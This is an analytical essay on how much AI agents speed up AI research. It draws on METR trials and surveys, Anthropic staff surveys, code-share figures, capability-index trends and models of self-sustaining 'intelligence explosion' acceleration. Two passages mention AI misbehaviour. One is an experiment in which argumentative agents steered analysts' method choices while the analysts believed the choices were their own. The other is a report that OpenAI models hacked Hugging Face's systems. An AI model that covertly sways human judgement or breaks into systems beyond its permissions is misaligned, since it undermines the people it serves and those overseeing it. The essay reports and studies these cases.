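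A person who still chooses the directions could benefit from asking Claude for a second opinion. If she can tell when its opinion is better than her own, she can avoid some detours and keep her good decisions. The laboratory would then choose directions better than people do alone, without handing over any choices.

People who ask an AI for advice can end up letting it make the choice. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, a Romanian news report, describes an Anthropic experiment in which 50 analysts used Claude Code to evaluate a fictional advice programme for farms. Each analyst made four choices of method, each between two reasonable options, and the researchers randomly assigned which option the agent would argue for. The analysts took the agent's side 86% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Among those who had already stated a preference for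 the other option, 60% switched. Yet 52% of those who answered a questionnaire afterwards said the final recommendation reflected their own judgement more than the agent's.

Following the agent did little harm because both options were reasonable, and experts may resist more when a suggestion is plainly bad. The agents had also been told to argue. But the result makes it harder to say what "people choose the directions" means in a laboratory with many persuasive assistants. People may approve every experiment while the agents' preferences determine much of the programme. That would speed up progress if the agents have good taste, but nobody may notice a blind spot that the agents share.

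### Weak researchers that still speed up research

Agents remain poor at carrying out whole research projects. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) gave agents the questions behind two unpublished papers and asked the original authors to assess the results. The agents had no trouble using hundreds of chip-hours on real experiments, and their hypotheses resembled the authors' first ideas. But the agents settled on unpromising approaches too quickly, even though the instructions required a minimum amount of early exploration. They made some minor findings but didn't answer either question.

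*AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration*, a forum post, argues that AIs' failures at research don't show whether they can speed it up. Companies can combine agents with people to shorten the time between a researcher's idea and its result. Agents can turn loose instructions into code, run experiments, and flag suspicious logic, odd data and runs that go wrong. These tasks take up much of a researcher's time, and companies can train models to do them with existing methods, partly by recording their own researchers at work.

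The post is right that an agent can save a researcher weeks without being able to do her job. But nearly everything on its list is implementation, so the limits on chips and human attention described above also restrict the gain. Failures at whole projects are still relevant to acceleration, because an agent that commits too early to a bad approach will use up chips on it until a person steps in. The faster agents work, the more often somebody has to check their approach.

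## What speedups have been measured so far?

Researchers have measured how existing AI affects the work of people who write code, and AI companies have published figures about their own staff. Most of these figures describe tasks, workers or amounts of code, so estimating the pace of research from them takes further assumptions. The multipliers in the models and forecasts rest on formulas and guesses about AI that doesn't exist yet.

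### Timing people at work

The largest speedups come from single tasks. In one case Anthropic describes, a routine software upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and a little text about the problem. Claude traced the crashes to one obscure debugging flag and confirmed a fix in about two hours. This work would normally have taken two to three days.

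Anthropic also asks each new model to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. But Anthropic chose the first example from many incidents, and the second has a fixed goal and a score that a computer can check. Measuring how much AI speeds up ordinary work requires comparing work done with AI to similar work done without it.

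Between February and June 2025, METR tested whether AI sped up software development. Sixteen experienced developers of large open-source projects supplied 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, most of them small enough to finish in an hour or two. For each task, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, although the developers believed it had sped them up by about 20%.

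That result is mainly of historical interest, because coding agents have improved so much since. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who did more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports the results as changes in task time, which the last column converts into speeds.

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Speed with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
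| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 times |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 times |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 times |

Both intervals from the second trial include zero, so the trial doesn't rule out that AI made no difference. METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided issues that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave developers less reason to accept working without AI on some tasks.

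Leaving a few tasks out of a trial can hide most of a speedup. Suppose a developer has nine two-hour tasks on which AI saves 10% of the time, and one 20-hour task that AI cuts to two hours. AI reduces the total from 38 hours to 18.2, a speedup of 2.1x. If she withholds the long task from the trial, the measured speedup is only 1.1x.

Agents also made it harder to record time, because some developers worked on something else while an agent was running and found it difficult to say how long each task had taken. METR calls its data very weak evidence about the size of the gain and is redesigning the study. The trial does show that developers came to value AI enough to turn down paid work without it.

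### Asking people what they gain

Surveys cost less than such a trial and can reach people who would not join one, but they measure people's beliefs about the speedup. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers and 71 researchers. It asked separately about speed (how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI) and value (how much more useful work people produced with AI). Speed and value differ when people take up "Cadillac tasks", which add more to output than to value.

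The median respondent reported a threefold gain in speed. METR also asked respondents about value in three ways, including how many copies of themselves working without AI their team would need to hire to replace them. The median answers to the three questions ranged from 1.4 to 2.

All of these figures are self-reported, and METR lists reasons to think they are too high. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to respond. METR's own staff, who know how badly developers misjudged AI in the first trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could check the public work of two of them and is confident that both exaggerated.

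On one of the value questions, respondents put their gain at a factor of 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and expected 2.5 for March 2027. If the amount above 1 grows exponentially, it doubled about every seven months over the past year. Kokotajlo's simple forecast of the Automated Coder assumes that it doubles every five months. The respondents' expectation for the coming year implies a doubling time of about 20 months, though people often underestimate exponential trends.

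Anthropic's staff report larger gains. In March 2026, the company polled 130 employees on its research teams, and the median respondent estimated producing around four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. Sixteen employees had reported that the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, raised their output by an average of 152%, to about 2.5 times as much, with answers ranging from 30% to 700%.

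Whether a fourfold gain in output means four times as much useful work depends on which tasks survey respondents had in mind. Anthropic says it asked about the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude most of the unimportant extras. METR suspects that respondents instead think of the tasks they now do with AI and estimate how long those would take by hand, which would inflate their answers. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* criticizes Anthropic for publishing almost nothing about how it ran the survey, which leaves the meaning of the fourfold claim unclear. It still calls careful surveys one of the best ways to track these gains, especially for models the public can't use.

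METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey in its review of the company's February 2026 risk report. It objected to the number of people asked, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed them. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. Anthropic itself expects the true gain in March was somewhat below fourfold.

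### Why fourfold output is not fourfold progress

A system card describes a new model's abilities and risks. In the card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic takes its staff's reports of a fourfold productivity gain seriously but estimates that overall progress was less than twice as fast. Promising ideas still need testing at scale, which takes computing power. Anthropic estimates that doubling the pace through productivity alone would need gains about ten times as large as those reported.

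We can turn that statement into an exponent for labour, as in the model with two inputs. If a 40-fold gain in researchers' output doubles the pace, the exponent is about 0.19, since 40^0.19 is roughly 2. A fourfold gain then makes progress 1.3 times as fast. In a formula that Kwa quotes, Greenblatt suggests a much higher exponent of 0.55, and the same fourfold gain would then make progress 2.1 times as fast. The table applies both exponents, and the 0.25 from the earlier illustration, to the gains people report.

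| Gain in researchers' output | Exponent 0.19 | Exponent 0.25 | Exponent 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 1.07 | 1.09 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1.14 | 1.19 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 2.1 |

A fourfold gain could mean a modest speedup or one that passes Anthropic's own threshold for concern, depending on the exponent. Anthropic hasn't published how it arrived at its exponent. Cunningham and colleagues also use engineers' reported gains to judge whether AI progress could sustain its own acceleration, so errors in the surveys affect that calculation.

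Anthropic's other reason for caution is that its employees overestimated Mythos Preview's early contributions. In the first weeks after the model became available inside the company, employees made several claims that it had independently delivered a major research contribution. When Anthropic followed up, it found that the contributions were real but smaller than people had thought, or of a different kind. Sometimes the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified, which is valuable but counts as implementation rather than choosing the direction.

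### What more code is worth

Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. This is the company's own figure, but it is based on records rather than on people's memories or opinions.

The share alone is weak evidence of speed, because a team could let AI write all of its code and finish no sooner. The eightfold rise in code per engineer is better evidence, though Anthropic says it almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Taken literally, the two figures mean that at most a fifth of the new total is not attributed to Claude, but that fifth could be up to 1.6 times all the code an engineer used to merge. Anthropic says this part includes automatically generated files and AI-written code that its tracking missed, so people probably type far less than that.

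Kwa uses the eightfold rise in merged code to estimate how much more research each person gets done. If coding took half of researchers' time and σ is 1, the gain is the square root of 8, or about 2.8. The eightfold rise could mean that coding became extremely fast but people didn't find extra code very valuable, or that coding sped up less and people valued the extra code enough to spend more time on it. Both cases give nearly the same gain, between 2.75 and 2.91 for σ between 0.5 and 2. The share of time that coding originally took matters more. A share of 40% would give 2.3, and 60% would give 3.5.

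The estimate falls when Kwa assumes that AI helps less with the code that matters most. In one version, routine code and high-stakes code each took half of people's coding time. AI makes routine code 23 times as fast to write but high-stakes code only 2.8 times as fast, and the estimated gain is a factor of 2.5. If the code is also about 1.8 times as long as it needs to be, the gain drops to around 2.

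Wordier code probably doesn't explain most of the rise in code per person. Output was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. AI was already writing most of the code at the start of that period, and Kwa has heard that newer models are not much wordier. He concedes that code may get longer once people stop reading it.

His central estimate is a gain of about 2.5 from coding agents alone, below the fourfold self-report and above most answers in METR's survey. With the exponents in the table, that gain would make progress 1.2 to 1.7 times as fast. Like his bound on σ, the estimate holds only if people divide their time in the way best for research.

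Averages per person also depend on who counts as a contributor. Anthropic includes anyone who has merged code in the past twelve months, so salespeople who start writing small programs could lower the average. In OpenAI's public Codex repository, 497 accounts contributed changes between April 2025 and June 2026. Epoch AI's analysis of the repository counts only 41 official collaborators, whose output better reflects the core team's work.

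Studies outside the labs also find large increases in activity. Pull requests rose to 2.09 times their baseline in a study by He and colleagues (2026). Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but releases by only 30%, with no matching increase in downloads.

A bottleneck later in the process could produce this pattern. Suppose each release takes one day of coding and three days of testing, reviewing and deciding what to include. Even if coding took no time, a release would take three days instead of four, so better coding agents could increase the number of releases by at most a third.

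Activity rose 180% while releases rose 30%, so activity per release roughly doubled. A bottleneck alone doesn't explain that change. Some of the added code may still be waiting for review. Developers may also be putting more features into each release, making many small changes where they used to make one large one, or writing tools they never intended to publish. Some projects may need more time before they are ready. The gap may also be narrower for a typical developer, since 180% is the highest figure found.

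The downloads are also hard to interpret. Users have limited time to try new software, so even good releases may compete for the same people. Or developers may have released their best ideas first, and AI may only have made weaker ones easy enough to finish.

An AI laboratory has similar stages. Its engineers write code, the chips run experiments, researchers interpret the results, and a few improvements end up in the next large model. Anthropic has already found that human code review slows it down. More experiments per researcher would correspond to more releases, and the number of improvements that work at full scale would be closer to the number of downloads. Companies publish the most about how code gets written and the least about which improvements reach the next large model.

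### How much of the research does AI lead?

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude carries out. The index uses Epoch AI's scale from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (AI works without a person). Raj's *AI is now building AI* explains that at level 3, AI does large chunks of the work under close human direction, while at level 4, it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic describes level 4 as AI "leading" the work.

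Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5. Raj adds that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on the company's most-used internal platform at any given time.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic built the index. The company extracted about 15,000 tasks from work records, internal messages and documents from July 2026, and sorted them into a tree with 378 categories in its finest tier. Claude then investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the level. The index is therefore self-reported, and its ratings come from the company's own model.

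Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, calls the figures the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. They are good evidence that agents took on longer tasks in those six months. But the index records who does the work, and a task can move from level 3 to level 4 without finishing any sooner. Many tasks may also have been just below the boundary in February, so a moderate improvement in Claude could have moved a large share of them across it.

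If the 26% were a share of people's former working time and AI now did that part unsupervised, researchers would get through 1.35 times as much work under Amdahl's law. With an exponent between 0.25 and 0.55, progress would be 1.08 to 1.2 times as fast. Supervision would reduce these figures and AI's help with the other 74% would raise them, but we can't tell from the index by how much.

Chan and colleagues warn that no single measure tracks automation or its effects perfectly, and they recommend combining several. Records of how researchers divide their time would be especially useful alongside the index, because they would show whether people spend the hours they save on choosing directions, checking agents' work or writing more code.

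OpenAI announced in September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The news site Help Net Security reported that more than half of the agents' successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed a person to intervene. An agent that needs one short correction during a six-hour task can still save most of that time. But the figure covers only successful tasks, so it leaves out the time people spend on failed attempts.

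Both companies therefore report something close to the hypothetical laboratory, with AI doing much of the implementation while people give the instructions. A matching jump in progress is harder to find. Anthropic's estimate that AI had less than doubled the pace of progress dates from April 2026, five months before the company published the index, so it doesn't cover any later gains. The estimate is also compatible with any multiplier below 2, including 1.5.

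### Looking for a bend in the trend

If AI were making research several times as fast, new models should also be improving faster. One way to check is with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score per model. Anthropic maintains its own version, based mostly on internal benchmarks. It fits one straight line to its best models' earlier scores and another to the later ones, then compares the slopes. For Mythos Preview, the later slope was 1.86 to 4.3 times the earlier one, depending on where the first line ended.

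Anthropic doesn't attribute this bend to AI. It interviewed the people behind the main advances, who said that the models available at the time hadn't helped them significantly. Anthropic calls these interviews its most direct evidence, but also the hardest to support in public, because the advances are secret. The size of the bend is also uncertain, since few of the benchmarks were difficult enough to test Mythos Preview. In June 2026, Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 described the new model's ability to do AI research as on the expected trendline and well below that of the company's human engineers.

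Tracing an advance to a person can show that the idea didn't come from AI, but not how much time agents saved by writing the code. In a laboratory where people choose the directions, every major advance would trace back to a human decision, even if agents had made research three times as fast. The interviews are useful evidence only because Anthropic also asked about help from AI.

The public ECI has been steadier. According to Epoch AI, the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, nearly twice as fast as before. A newer estimate, with data up to September 2026, puts the rise at 14 points a year since September 2024. Coding agents can't have started the faster trend, because it began before they were widely used. The trend also didn't clearly steepen while Anthropic's code output grew eightfold.

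If each ECI point corresponds to the same percentage gain in effective compute, software and computing power each supply half of this gain, and progress without AI's help would be 14 points a year, then a progress multiplier of 5 would produce 42 points a year. A multiplier of 2 would produce 21, and a multiplier of 1.3 would produce only 16. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a gain of about 16 points a year, but two models are far too few to distinguish 16 from 14. The trend is good evidence against a multiplier of 5 today, but it provides little evidence about whether there is a small one.

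The calculation assumes that progress without AI would have continued at its old pace, but nobody knows whether it would have. Improvements tend to become harder to find, so AI could be speeding up research even if the trend looks steady. For example, if software progress would otherwise have slowed by a fifth, a multiplier of 1.25 would exactly cancel the slowdown.

Other research inputs are changing too. Kwa estimates that computing power grows about threefold a year, which by Greenblatt's exponents raises total research input by a factor of about 1.6 a year. If the multiplier from AI's help rose from 1 (no speedup) to 1.3 over 18 months, it would add another factor of about 1.2 a year, which is easy to miss if the supply of chips or the number of researchers grows unevenly. The opposite error is also possible, because faster growth in computing power could sustain the trend while AI contributed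 nothing.

Delays add to the problem because ideas tested in the first half of 2026, when code per person at Anthropic rose most steeply, may take months to reach a released model. Companies can also choose to go slower. Ghaffary notes that OpenAI paused some of its training after its models hacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Such a pause lowers the points gained that year even if AI makes every remaining week of research more productive.

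A more direct check would track how much computing power one laboratory needs each year to train a model of fixed quality. Cunningham and colleagues list the growth rate of this training efficiency among the biggest unknowns that companies could help resolve. Changes in staff, chips and the difficulty of finding improvements would also affect the results, so the laboratory would have to publish those figures too in order to separate out AI's contribution.

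## Could the speedup feed on itself while people still choose the directions?

Better AI could speed up the research that produces the next, still better AI, so that the speedup keeps growing instead of staying at, say, 1.5 times. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, decades of progress could then happen in years, though experts disagree about whether automating research would accelerate AI that much.

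Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI can keep it going without growth in any outside input, such as human researchers or chips. A feedback loop alone isn't enough to make an acceleration self-sustaining. For example, engineers use computers to design better chips, yet chipmakers have needed more and more researchers to maintain the same rate of improvement.

### Each improvement is harder than the last

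The economist Charles Jones described this problem in a 1995 model of growth, which Cunningham and colleagues apply to AI. With a constant λ and *d*, it says

growth rate of *S* = *L*^λ / *S*^*d*.

As before, *S* is software efficiency, *L* is research labour, λ describes the returns to adding researchers, and *d* describes how quickly improvements get harder to find.

Suppose λ and *d* are both 1, and a laboratory with a fixed staff takes a year to double its software efficiency. The next doubling takes two years, and the one after that takes four. If automated coding doubles the laboratory's effective labour, the same doublings take six months, one year and two years. The laboratory reaches each level of efficiency in half the time, but each doubling still takes twice as long as the one before.

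AI companies have avoided this slowdown by adding staff and chips. Cunningham and colleagues assume that staff, chips and software efficiency have each roughly tripled every year. If companies stopped adding staff and chips, AI would have to supply the extra research effort.

### Around the loop

Better software makes AI more capable, and more capable AI adds to research effort, which combines human labour, AI labour and experiment compute. Suppose software efficiency rises by 1%. Finding further improvements becomes *d*% harder. Meanwhile, capability rises by *p*%, and each 1% of extra capability raises research effort by *q*%. Research effort is then *p* × *q*% higher, which speeds up discovery by λ × *p* × *q*%. Progress accelerates if this outweighs the added difficulty, which means

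(λ/*d*) × *q* × *p* > 1.

Each of the three factors is an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1%. The ratio λ/*d* is the return to research. As long as software efficiency grows at a steady rate, the return equals that rate divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues set it to 1 because software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year.

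They measure capability with the ECI and treat each point as the same proportional increase in capability. In Epoch AI's data on past models, each doubling of training compute goes with a gain of about 4.5 points, which makes *p* about 6.5. They assume that doubling software efficiency has the same effect.

With these values, *q* has to exceed 1/6.5, so each ECI point must raise research effort by about 15%. A doubling of software efficiency adds 4.5 points, which at that rate roughly doubles research effort, just enough to produce the next doubling as quickly as the last. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive.

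### Nine percent per point

To estimate how much AI has contributed, Cunningham and colleagues start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released alongside its coding agent in February 2025. Studies at the time found no conclusive speedup from AI. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold gain in output. That works out to a compounded gain of about 9% per point. Meeting the condition would have required a nearly twelvefold gain over the same 16 points.

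Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress isn't yet accelerating by itself, but they call the calculation very rough. The fourfold figure comes from users of Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16 points end at Claude Opus 4.8. The threshold is also uncertain because it depends on how fast software has been improving. The table applies their formula to several growth rates they collected and holds everything else fixed.

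| Yearly growth in software efficiency | Return to research | Gain in research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (small models) | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold (frontier models) | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

A threshold near 15% per ECI point is more believable than one near 7%. The lower threshold, which 9% per point would already meet, assumes that software efficiency grows tenfold a year. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year, so tenfold software growth on top of that should have added about 25 ECI points a year, but the best score has risen by only about 14 or 15. Threefold software growth would have added 16 to 18, which is much closer.

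The 9% itself is probably too high. It is based on a self-report that Anthropic considers somewhat inflated, and on the assumption that a gain in people's output raises all research effort by the same proportion, although chips supply much of that effort. With the labour exponents of 0.25 to 0.55 used earlier, a fourfold gain in output raises research effort by a factor of 1.4 to 2.1, or only 2–5% per point.

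The paper also suggests a way to estimate *q* without relying on how productive people feel. One more ECI point appears to be worth as much as using 15–30% more computing power to run AI researchers. If a laboratory spends a tenth of its research budget on running them, the extra point raises total research effort by about a tenth of that, or 1.5–3%. For the extra point to raise total effort by 15%, the laboratory would have to spend at least half of its budget this way. The 15–30% range comes from 2023 research on older models, and companies don't publish how much of their research budgets they spend on running AI researchers. OpenAI has said that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months, so that share must have started at 1% or less.

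Such rapid growth is one reason to expect *q* to rise. Another is that the 9% is an average over a period when AI went from helping little to helping a lot. If AI had raised output by only 25% over the first eight of those 16 points, the last eight would have multiplied it by a further 3.2, or about 15% per point. Cunningham and colleagues also note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They therefore don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

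### Growth spurts

Even if the product of the three elasticities rises above 1, it may not stay there. Cunningham and colleagues use the term "growth spurt" for an acceleration that ends because AI improves some algorithms but not others.

Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Once that process is ten times as efficient, training takes 55% of the original computing power, so overall efficiency has risen 1.8-fold. However efficient that process becomes, overall efficiency can't more than double. The improved process now uses only 9% of the remaining computing power, so making it another 10% more efficient barely changes the total, and progress stalls until someone improves the other process.

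Some algorithms also have little room for improvement. If a program uses half of a chip's capacity, better code can at most double its speed.

Progress can stall in the same way when AI improves only some research tasks. In the invented laboratory, where people keep 40% of the work, automating implementation makes research labour at most 6.25 times as productive at σ = 1/2. With a labour exponent of 0.25, total research effort can rise by at most a factor of 1.6. A self-sustaining acceleration needs research effort to grow by at least 15% per ECI point, so the whole gain could sustain it for only about three points. The table repeats the calculation for laboratories where people keep less of the work.

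| Share of the original work that people keep | Maximum gain in research labour | Longest possible spurt, labour exponent 0.25 | Longest possible spurt, labour exponent 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 6.25-fold | 3 points | 7 points |
| 20% | 25-fold | 5 points | 12 points |
| 5% | 400-fold | 10 points | 21 points |

A spurt in the hypothetical laboratory could cover at most the amount of progress that takes three to six months at the recent pace of about 14 points a year. Real laboratories have already used up part of this gain. If implementation improves too slowly to add 15% per point, the laboratory gets only a gradual, one-time gain, without a spurt.

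How long the spurt lasts depends heavily on how much work it takes to choose directions. It also depends on σ, because the gain has no ceiling if σ is 1.

Revenue could keep progress accelerating for longer, even if AI never made a research decision, because more capable AI brings in more money to spend on chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in an extended model but leave it out of their calibration, partly because it works more slowly. Companies have to build data centres first, and local opposition in the United States led to at least 20 projects being cancelled in the first three months of 2026. Extra chips would also raise the pace of AI progress without raising the progress multiplier.

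### A human share that keeps shrinking

These spurts end because people's share of the work stops shrinking. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI finds that research can accelerate without limit if that share keeps shrinking, even if it never reaches zero.

In his model, AI improves in two ways. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much of that work it does with a given amount of computing power. If *S* now stands for the general level of AI technology, the share of tasks that only people can do falls in proportion to *S*^(−μ), and efficiency rises in proportion to *S*^η. With a fixed number of people and chips, progress keeps accelerating only if both

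λη/*d* > 1 (the efficiency condition) and

λμ/((1 − σ)*d*) > 1 (the capability condition).

The capability condition comes from the ceiling in the task model, (human share)^(−1/(1−σ)). People hold research back at every stage, but the ceiling rises as the human share shrinks. The condition requires the ceiling to rise faster than new improvements get harder to find.

The efficiency condition is necessary because a fixed supply of chips can run only a limited number of AI researchers. If AI learns to do more kinds of tasks but still needs as much compute to run, the laboratory has to spread the same AI labour over more work. Efficiency gains add to the supply of AI labour, much as population growth adds researchers in models of human research.

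If people keep setting all the directions, the human share stops falling once AI takes over implementation. At that point μ is zero and the capability condition fails, however cheap AI becomes. In the invented laboratory, the speedup would approach its ceiling, and then progress would slow as it does in Jones's model.

### What the data say about the two conditions

Tadepalli estimates both conditions from recent trends. He assumes that AI's efficiency at a fixed task grows about 2.5-fold a year and that the research staff of leading laboratories grows about 2.4-fold a year. Dividing the logarithm of the first rate by the logarithm of the second gives an efficiency return of 1.07, barely above the required 1.

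He measures capability by METR's time horizon, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and attributes 46% of its growth to better software. He then looks at how long people needed for 96 of METR's software and research tasks. If research work has a similar mix of long and short tasks, each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. This gives a capability return of 3.45, well above 1.

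To account for uncertainty, he drew 200,000 combinations of inputs from ranges based on published estimates. Both conditions held in 49% of them, only the capability condition in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in 7%. He stresses that 49% isn't the probability of an intelligence explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose and on data that are too noisy to support a precise probability. He is more confident that efficiency is usually the tighter limit. It had the lower return in 80% of the combinations. Knowing how fast efficiency is growing would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

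For a laboratory that might keep people in charge of directions, the capability estimate matters more, and it is less well supported than the precise figure of 3.45 implies. Only 15 of the 96 tasks took people more than four hours, and Tadepalli uses those 15 to estimate how much work long tasks contain. METR's tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring, whereas a researcher may choose a direction in an afternoon and wait months to learn whether it was a good choice. AI could finish coding projects of any length and still be bad at choosing directions, so a longer time horizon doesn't show that people are doing a smaller share of the direction-setting.

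The model also leaves out experiment compute, which Tadepalli calls one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. This omission and the time horizon data both make the result more useful as a condition to watch than as a forecast. The condition shows that research can accelerate without a laboratory automating everything, but only if the laboratory keeps automating.

### If AI does all of the research

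In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson assume that AI can already do every research task and ask whether progress would then accelerate on a fixed supply of chips. The answer depends on *r*, their version of the return to research, which is the number of times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

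They explain this with a simple example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double the efficiency of AI software, so the same chips can then run two AI researchers. Each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last in their first version, and 1.5 times as many in their second. The last column of the table adds a human bottleneck to their second version. People can suggest and judge ideas for only four papers a month, however many AI researchers are available.

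| Doubling | Each needs 3 times the papers | Each needs 1.5 times the papers | 1.5 times the papers, with people choosing four a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 months | 2 months | 2 months |
| Second | 3 months | 1.5 months | 1.5 months |
| Third | 4.5 months | 1.1 months | 1.1 months |
| Fourth | 6.8 months | 0.8 months | 1.7 months |
| Fifth | 10.1 months | 0.6 months | 2.5 months |

Without the human limit, progress in the 1.5-fold case accelerates until it becomes infinite in the model after eight months, though in reality physical limits would stop it sooner. With the limit, progress speeds up for three doublings and then slows down. A value of *r* above 1 therefore doesn't ensure that progress keeps accelerating when extra AI researchers have to wait for human decisions.

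Eth and Davidson estimate *r* from past improvements in algorithms. For image recognition, an analysis by Epoch AI gives a median of 1.4 and a range of 0.8 to 2.4. They raise their general estimate to between 1 and 4 because the historical data omit some improvements, such as better software around a model. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2 because past researchers had growing supplies of chips and automated ones might not. Since that range extends well below 1, they consider an explosion fairly likely but far from certain.

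They also show that progress can be fast without accelerating. If software first doubles in a month and *r* is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, yet software still improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. A large one-time gain could therefore leave governments with little time to respond. But the one-month figure assumes a vast workforce of AI researchers that need no human decisions. Eth and Davidson expect partial automation to speed up research considerably too, because people could concentrate on the remaining tasks, but they don't model how much.

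In September 2026, Chan et al., a group of more than 20 researchers that includes Eth and Davidson, reached a similar conclusion about full automation. Using average estimates from three areas of AI research, they calculate that progress would become ten times as fast in about 17 months if nothing else slowed it down. They use a λ of 1.4, which means doubling the number of researchers makes discoveries 2.6 times as fast. This is hard to reconcile with the usual view that added researchers partly duplicate each other's work. With a lower λ and the same return to research, progress would still accelerate, but more slowly.

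Their formal model covers only full automation. They discuss partial automation separately, listing hard-to-automate tasks as one of four possible obstacles. The others are diminishing returns, limited compute and data, and slow processes such as long training runs. They argue that hard-to-automate tasks need not prevent an explosion if automation advances quickly enough, relying on a theoretical paper by Davidson and three co-authors in which AI automates research on both software and chips. They acknowledge that nobody has data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much those tasks would hold back the rest.

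Chan et al. agree with Cunningham and colleagues that AI's contribution has not yet reached the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, and they think newer systems are probably getting close. They may be right about companies that hand more of their research to AI with each new model. A company that automated implementation and left every choice of direction to people could get a large initial speedup, but further improvements in its AI would add less and less to the pace of its research.
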